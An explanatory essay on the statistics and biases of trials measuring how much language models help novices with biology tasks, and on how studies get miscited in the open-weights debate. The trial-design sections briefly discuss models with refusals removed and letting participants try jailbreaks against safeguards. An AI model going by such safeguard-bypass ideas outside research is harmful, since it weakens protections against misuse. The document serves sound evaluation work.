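The square root is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the measured difference. A measured difference must exceed 1.64 standard errors to count as significant, and the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of trials to reach significance. Adding 13.4 points to 6.6% gives 20%, the 0.20 in the formula, which one finds by trying values until the two sides agree. The trial was therefore likely to detect an increase only if models at least tripled the success rate, from 5 people in 76 to about 15.

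The researchers had planned a stronger test. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they assumed that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected.

Low success rates greatly increase the number of people a trial needs. These figures are for a two-sided test at the 5% level:

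| Rise in the success rate | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 434 | 718 |
| 5% to 15% | 140 | 231 |
| 30% to 60% | 42 | 68 |

Detecting a doubling from 5% takes about ten times as many people as detecting a doubling from 30%.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend 95% power because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* focuses more on avoiding false discoveries, so it recommends a stricter significance cutoff of 0.005 for new claims. A trial that followed both recommendations would need about 1,100 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

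Low power can also make uplift look too large. Suppose models truly doubled the success rate in a trial like Active Site's, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The measured difference would have to reach about 8 percentage points to be significant, so every significant result would overstate the true gain of 6.6 points. Anthropic's planning trials are vulnerable to this problem because they had 8 to 10 people per group. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues lists a significant ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one trial and a nonsignificant ratio of 1.5 for the same model in a later trial.

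### Which effects an interval excludes

Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical task was a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of people succeeded with the internet alone, this interval would be consistent with 7.4% to 26% succeeding with a model. It excludes a tripling but includes a doubling, which could matter a lot if the harm is severe enough.

Readers cannot tell from "no significant difference" which of these effects a trial has excluded. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and claim safety only if the data exclude effects of that size. Active Site's pooled estimate would support a claim of safety if the limit were three times the control group's success rate, but not if it were twice that rate.

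The choice of limit therefore matters as much as the data. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about. That seems too high, because a model that quadrupled an attacker's chances would pass. Anthropic used a fivefold threshold in its planning trial of Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that the internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would mean scoring 125%. Anthropic did not say whether the scale stopped at 100%, but if it did, no model could have crossed the threshold.

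### Why uplift can look too small

When almost nobody succeeds at a task, two groups will look alike even if the model helps a lot with part of it. Success was this rare in Active Site's laboratory, on the harder attacks in RAND's 2025 hacking trial, and in Reflection's trial of Beam, where 17 of 20 people scored zero. Counting intermediate steps recovers some of the lost information, though getting further matters only if it leads to more successes. Larger pilot studies would also help. Active Site's pilot and the experts it consulted both made the tasks seem easier than they were.

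Refusals in the model group also make a trial understate the uplift a modified open model could provide. RAND's planning trial has this weakness, because one of its two chatbots refused many questions. Researchers should leave the safeguards on, however, if they want to measure what an ordinary account with a closed model adds.

Participants may also get less out of a model than a practiced user would. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said participants given models often used them less than researchers expected, although some relied on them too much and forgot they could also search the web. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training, yet some people in the model group hardly used the models. Training only the model group could have inflated the apparent uplift, because lessons on using AI can also teach some biology.

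More skilled use might not have changed Active Site's result, since heavier users did no better at growing cells. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the model alone in every uplift study, which can help show whether the user or the model limits performance. The models Zhang and colleagues tested often did better alone than people did using them, which suggests that the users were limiting performance.

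Testing only novices probably underestimates what some trained people could gain, because trained people are better at spotting bad advice. Meta's hacking experts, however, gained nothing from Llama 3. Active Site found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited more, but everyone in its trial was a novice. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon excluded people with medium or high skill, so their finding of no material uplift in biology doesn't apply to a graduate student in virology.

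Null results also go out of date. They remain evidence about the models people used, but they usually understate what better models can do. Participants in Active Site's study often got wrong advice from models on choosing DNA, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make this mistake. A better model can even appear during a study. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and only 11% of participants used it.

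Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is worrying. This would be much faster, but too few trials exist so far to fit the formula reliably. Their review lists nine evaluations, four of which did not report a sample size.

### Why uplift can look too large

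Benchmark questions are the clearest source of exaggeration, because nobody has to use the answers. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In one popular set, the model has to find an error that the test's designers added to a published laboratory protocol, but someone planning an attack could download the correct version.

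Testing people as well as models doesn't completely solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without. The average scores imply a lower ratio, about 3.5, but that is still far above Active Site's 1.42 for a typical laboratory task. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, but their participants and tasks differed, so the gap is not purely a difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work. It is still a good reason not to treat a gain on written questions as a gain in practical ability.

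A model also looks more useful than it is when the control group has worse resources than people have in real life. Active Site's control group could read online forums but could not post questions, email or message anyone. These rules excluded human help, which would have made the results hard to interpret. But a real novice can often ask someone knowledgeable, unless fear of exposure stops them. In Meta's planning trial of Llama 3, the model could consult hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had chosen. If the control teams had to find such papers themselves, part of any gain would have come from access to the papers rather than from the model.

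Blocking AI summaries in search results is right for comparing against a world without language models, but it overstates what one more model adds today, because ordinary web searches now often include AI answers. Active Site's control group also became increasingly convinced that not having AI was a disadvantage, which may have made them try less hard and widened the gap between the groups.

### Biases that can work in either direction

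Harmless stand-ins can make uplift look too large or too small. Ho and Berg note that a laboratory trial may overestimate uplift if the task is too simple, or if researchers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. Suppose 10% of people in a well-equipped laboratory succeed without a model and 20% succeed with one, but only one person in ten could get access to such a laboratory. The real gain is then 1 percentage point, not 10, although the model still doubles the chance of success. If the model also helps people obtain equipment, the trial will not measure that benefit.

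A real attacker may also have more time and determination than a study participant. Most participants in the written part of Zhang and colleagues' study were staff who earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with difficult problems. Short trials will understate uplift if models are most useful to people who persist for months, but overstate it if persistence lets people with only a search engine catch up.

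The public evidence understates the risk if companies or governments withhold the most alarming results, and it can overstate the risk if researchers don't publish studies that found nothing. Ho and Berg doubt that companies withhold details only for safety, because companies also leave out harmless details such as the range of possible scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body with the results. This would let outsiders rely on more than the company's word without giving attackers useful information.

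### A trial with three groups

Researchers could measure how much open weights add to misuse by randomly assigning people to three groups: one with only the internet, one with the internet and a leading closed model with its normal safeguards, and one with the internet and a modified open model. The difference between the open-model and internet-only groups would measure the open model's total uplift. The difference between the open-model and closed-model groups would measure how much releasing the weights had added. Amazon's trial also had three groups, but they differed in when people could use the same unreleased model, so it could not measure the effect of releasing weights.

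People in the closed-model group would have to be free to reword requests and try jailbreaks, and the provider would have to be free to ban them. Otherwise the trial would misjudge how well the safeguards work. A fourth group, using the closed model without safeguards, would show whether any difference came from refusals or from one model being more capable, but the other three groups would be enough to measure the effect of releasing the weights.

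The sample size a trial needs depends mostly on the gap in success rates between the open and closed models. Suppose 5% of participants succeed with the internet alone, 8% with the closed model and 9% with the open one. Detecting the difference between the open model and the internet alone with 80% power would take about 640 people per group. Detecting the one-point difference between the two models would take about 12,200 per group, which is too many for a laboratory trial. If the task were easier, and 25% succeeded with the closed model and 40% with the open one, a trial would need about 150 people per group for 80% power or 250 for 95%. With three groups, that is roughly 450 to 750 people in total.

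That is three to five times as many as Active Site had. Its trial cost $1.9 million, so if every expense grew in proportion, the larger one would cost about $5.6 million to $9.3 million. The actual cost could be lower, because most of Active Site's costs were fixed. A trial of written plans would not need a laboratory, but it would still take a lot of work. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and at least four experts graded each of about 700 plans, including the revised ones, which meant roughly 2,800 reviews.

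The hardest design problem is that a safe task may not trigger the closed model's safeguards. If participants ask how to grow harmless cells, the closed model will probably help, and the trial will show that safeguards make little difference. Asking for help with a dangerous virus would test the safeguards realistically, but researchers could not let participants carry out the work. Researchers could use a dangerous scenario for a written planning trial and a harmless one for the laboratory. For the laboratory trial, they could also ask the closed model's developer to set its filters to treat the harmless task as dangerous. This would be artificial, and the result would depend on how closely the developer imitated its real filters.

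The written trial would also give hundreds of people a model willing to discuss weapons. At a minimum, researchers would need to vet participants, keep the modified model on their own secure computers and control who could see the plans. An ethics board approved Active Site's much safer trial, and a separate group of biosecurity, virology and national security experts advised on its design and authorized publication. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep confidential records of researchers' study plans and have independent experts review the methods before data collection begins. Researchers could then prove they had chosen their main outcome and sample size in advance, even if the task details had to stay secret.

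Small descriptive studies, such as the one by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos, could improve the design of a larger trial by showing why a model helps or misleads people. But they can easily miss rare events, including the rare success that matters most for misuse. If 5% of people could complete a dangerous task with a model, a study of ten people would have only a 40% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 98% for a study of 76.

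## How the same studies are cited for opposite conclusions

Few trials are large enough to settle an argument about open-weight models, so people on both sides cite the same small set. A cited study may have tested a different kind of model, had no comparison group, or included a caveat that later writers dropped.

### An audit of one policy paper

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked the sources on biological risk cited in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a GovAI policy paper from the same year that argued some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn looked for evidence that language models give people information they could not easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of such information is what stops people from making biological weapons. 1a3orn found no good evidence of this in any of the sources.

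Some citations overstated their sources. GovAI's paper cited, as a sign of risk, a tester who had used GPT-4 to order a new molecule to his house. The tester had first connected GPT-4 to four specialized tools, including one for planning chemical syntheses, and the molecule resembled a cancer drug. 1a3orn thought that anyone able to set this up probably didn't need the model. The paper also said that testing of Anthropic's Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risk", but Anthropic had called the effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" and had not published the data.

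The scientific sources were no stronger. One was an overview whose author wrote that it "remains an open question" how much better language models are than search engines at teaching people about dangerous biology. Another was an experiment in which three groups of students asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, with no control group using only a search engine. GovAI's paper cited this experiment twice, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cited it when predicting that AI would let more people commit bioterrorism. Two of GovAI's other sources also cited it, so the seemingly separate pieces of evidence rested partly on the same experiment.

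1a3orn also reviewed the hackathon study by Gopal and colleagues, which came out during the audit. Critics had complained that the team trained its model on virology papers and then criticized the model for containing information from them. In a second version of the study, the team added that this training had made almost no difference. 1a3orn pointed out that the paper described no experiment comparing the model before and after the training, so readers can't verify that claim from the paper.

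### What the replies got right

One of the hackathon study's authors replied that a group using Google would have made the study much more rigorous, but that the team had considered this and decided against it. The author agreed that the study did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but still expected future models to do so.

Other readers defended the GovAI paper, whose authors had written in a footnote that they were not claiming existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the audit should have paid more attention to this, but objected that the paper described dangers from models that might be far in the future while recommending action soon. 1a3orn had also treated the paper as representative partly because four AI policy experts had praised it, but a reader pointed out that all four were among its co-authors.

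1a3orn was also suspicious because one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded most of the groups behind the key sources. An employee of another organization funded by Open Philanthropy replied that the foundation rarely told researchers what to study. Another reader noted that the foundation had also funded the institute where a researcher argued that knowledge was not the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Shared funding is a good reason to check a study carefully, but the missing control group would be a flaw regardless of the funder.

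The most interesting disagreement was over whether a study without a control group can justify caution. One commenter thought the hackathon was enough to support temporary regulation while researchers ran better tests. Someone else objected that it provided no evidence of increased risk at all. The first commenter was using "evidence" in a broad sense, to mean any result that is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule shows how much such a result should change someone's mind:

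Odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that open models greatly help novices, and a study then finds that novices using a model can find most of the information they need. If this result is 90% likely when models greatly help and 60% likely when a search engine would have worked as well, it raises the probability from 20% to only 27%. A controlled trial with a large gap between the groups might be eight times as likely if models greatly help as if they don't, which would raise the probability from 20% to 67%.

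A study without a control group can therefore provide evidence but barely change a conclusion. Someone could reasonably support restrictions at 27%, since a pandemic might kill millions, but the same person would probably have supported them at 20%. Their argument then depends on how bad the harm would be and on the downsides of restrictions, and much less on the study. 1a3orn also doubted that temporary rules would stay temporary, because regulators are usually cautious and many campaigners wanted the limits to become stricter over time.

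### A null result that covers too much

Defenders of open models can make the opposite mistake with RAND's 2024 study, in which chatbots did not significantly improve plans for a biological attack. Peppin and colleagues included it in their review and concluded that current language models posed no immediate risk. That conclusion covers open-weight models, but RAND did not give any team a model with its refusals removed, and one of its two chatbots refused many questions. Some of the people who wrote the review worked at Cohere and Mistral, which publish model weights, so defenders of open models can have a stake in the answer, as critics can.

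Teams using RAND's less restrictive chatbot, LLM B, scored slightly lower than teams with only the internet. A review of studies on AI and biology, posted online in May 2026, switched the two chatbots' results and reported that LLM A lowered scores and LLM B raised them. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the error makes the less restrictive chatbot look more helpful, which is what someone worried about open weights would expect.

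An accurate quotation can still repeat an error in its source. An online discussion of the RAND study quotes 0.0001% as the share of terrorist attacks over 50 years that used a biological weapon, but the counts in the same sentence, 36 attacks out of 209,706, give about 0.017%. The quoted percentage is too low by a factor of about 170, although such attacks are still very rare.

### Three estimates from one laboratory trial

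Active Site's laboratory trial is unusually easy to cite for either side. In the abstract of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the researchers report no significant difference in how many people completed the core tasks, and also an "approximate 1.4-fold increase" in success on a typical task. The full paper includes a third estimate:

| What the researchers estimated | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
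|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, from the actual counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing all three core tasks, from a statistical model using all five tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Succeeding at a typical task of this kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first two ratios describe the same outcome but point in opposite directions. People with AI were slightly less likely to finish, but they did better on most individual tasks, and the statistical model takes that into account. The researchers had planned only the first analysis before they saw the data. Active Site's public summary gives completion rates of 5% and 7%, then puts the uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the statistical model. Readers could easily mistake it for the margin of error on the two completion rates, which is much wider.

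The May 2026 review also misreports this trial. It says "no group was able to complete all the core tasks", although nine people did, four with AI and five without. It calls the improvement in cell culture significant without mentioning that it was significant only among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. This omission is understandable, because the researchers write in their discussion that AI "did improve cell culture performance".

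A bigger problem is the review's conclusion that any uplift for novices in the laboratory is "not large enough to be dangerous." By the review's own account, the laboratory trials were too small to reach statistical significance, so they can't support that conclusion.

### What the news reports left out

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published soon after the trial, correctly reported that 5% to 7% of each group finished and that AI did not significantly help. But it described the comparison as AI against the internet, although the AI group had both, and it did not mention how uncertain the result was. The headline of Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, by contrast, makes AI look more helpful than it was. The 69% is accurate, but 55% of people succeeded without AI, a difference of 14 percentage points.

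The Economist's *Bio hazards* (2026) gives the main result correctly. It also reports that Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, warned against dismissing the fact that any novices could synthesize a virus. The virus was harmless, and participants practiced the stages separately rather than carrying out the whole process. About 12% of the people without AI also produced it, so the novices' success shows what novices can do but not how much AI adds. In his essay for METR, Righetti concluded, more reassuringly, that the current risk was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark scores. The two statements are compatible, but quoting only one could make him sound either alarmed or relaxed.

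The same article says two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could assist with a difficult stage of making poliovirus. This appears to refer to Brent and McKelvey's paper, in which nobody tested the models' advice in a laboratory. The article also doesn't mention that one of the three models was open-weight, the detail most relevant to a debate about publishing weights.

In a related editorial, *From cyber-security to biosecurity*, The Economist warned that AI might soon let people synthesize viruses. Its evidence included Claude Mythos beating every human tested on some biology problems. The news article is more cautious and reports that even the best plans experts made with Mythos had flaws. The two don't contradict each other, because the editorial made a prediction, but the test scores alone are weak support for that prediction.

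Organizations also tend to describe their own studies favorably. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that its pilot showed "ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The pilot had ten participants and no statistically significant results. OpenAI, which supplied the models, has an interest in showing that they are useful.

Scale Labs, which helped run the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, emphasized that novices with AI beat trained experts on several tests and "consistently outperformed" people using only the internet, though the AI group scored slightly lower than the internet-only group on one long virology task. *Novice Uplift?* stressed that average accuracy in the same trial rose from 5% to only 17%. The gain was large compared with what novices could do without AI, but they still got most answers wrong. Which fact matters more depends on whether a would-be attacker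 needs one correct answer or a long series of them.

Asking people to put numbers on what a result means can make the result harder to distort. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed forecasters the Active Site results and each other's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. The forecasters also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A headline reporting the fivefold figure could lead readers to think the danger had also grown fivefold.

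### "Months behind" and "only months behind"

AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, and warned against applying the estimate to other subjects. This estimate can also be cited for opposite conclusions, either to reassure people that open models are behind or to alarm them that the gap is so short.

News coverage of AISI's later tests can also seem contradictory. In July 2026, Shen's headline described Kimi K3 as "well behind" its American rivals. After Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, Faisal's headline was that it "matches" Claude Mythos 5. Both were accurate. Shen compared Kimi K3 with the best American models, including on a test of exploit writing where it was especially weak. Faisal compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a closed model that was already more than four months old, using results from three simulated networks. Anyone citing either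 headline as the current gap between open and closed models would need to add the date, the models compared and the test.

### Questions to ask of any citation

1. Which model did people use, and could anyone download it? If it was closed, were open-weight models of the time as good?
2. Were the safeguards on, off or, as in Active Site's trial, partly on?
3. What did the comparison group have: only the internet, or a closed model with its safeguards on?
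4. How large an effect could the study have missed?
5. Who ran the study, who paid for it, and who could have stopped its publication? Active Site's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by AI companies, and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Each had one representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, although the researchers say that funders had no authority over the design.

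In a mid-2025 trial, closed models without safety classifiers did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed three harmless laboratory tasks, compared with the internet alone. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of that share. The claim that "a trial found AI doesn't help novices make viruses" leaves out these details.
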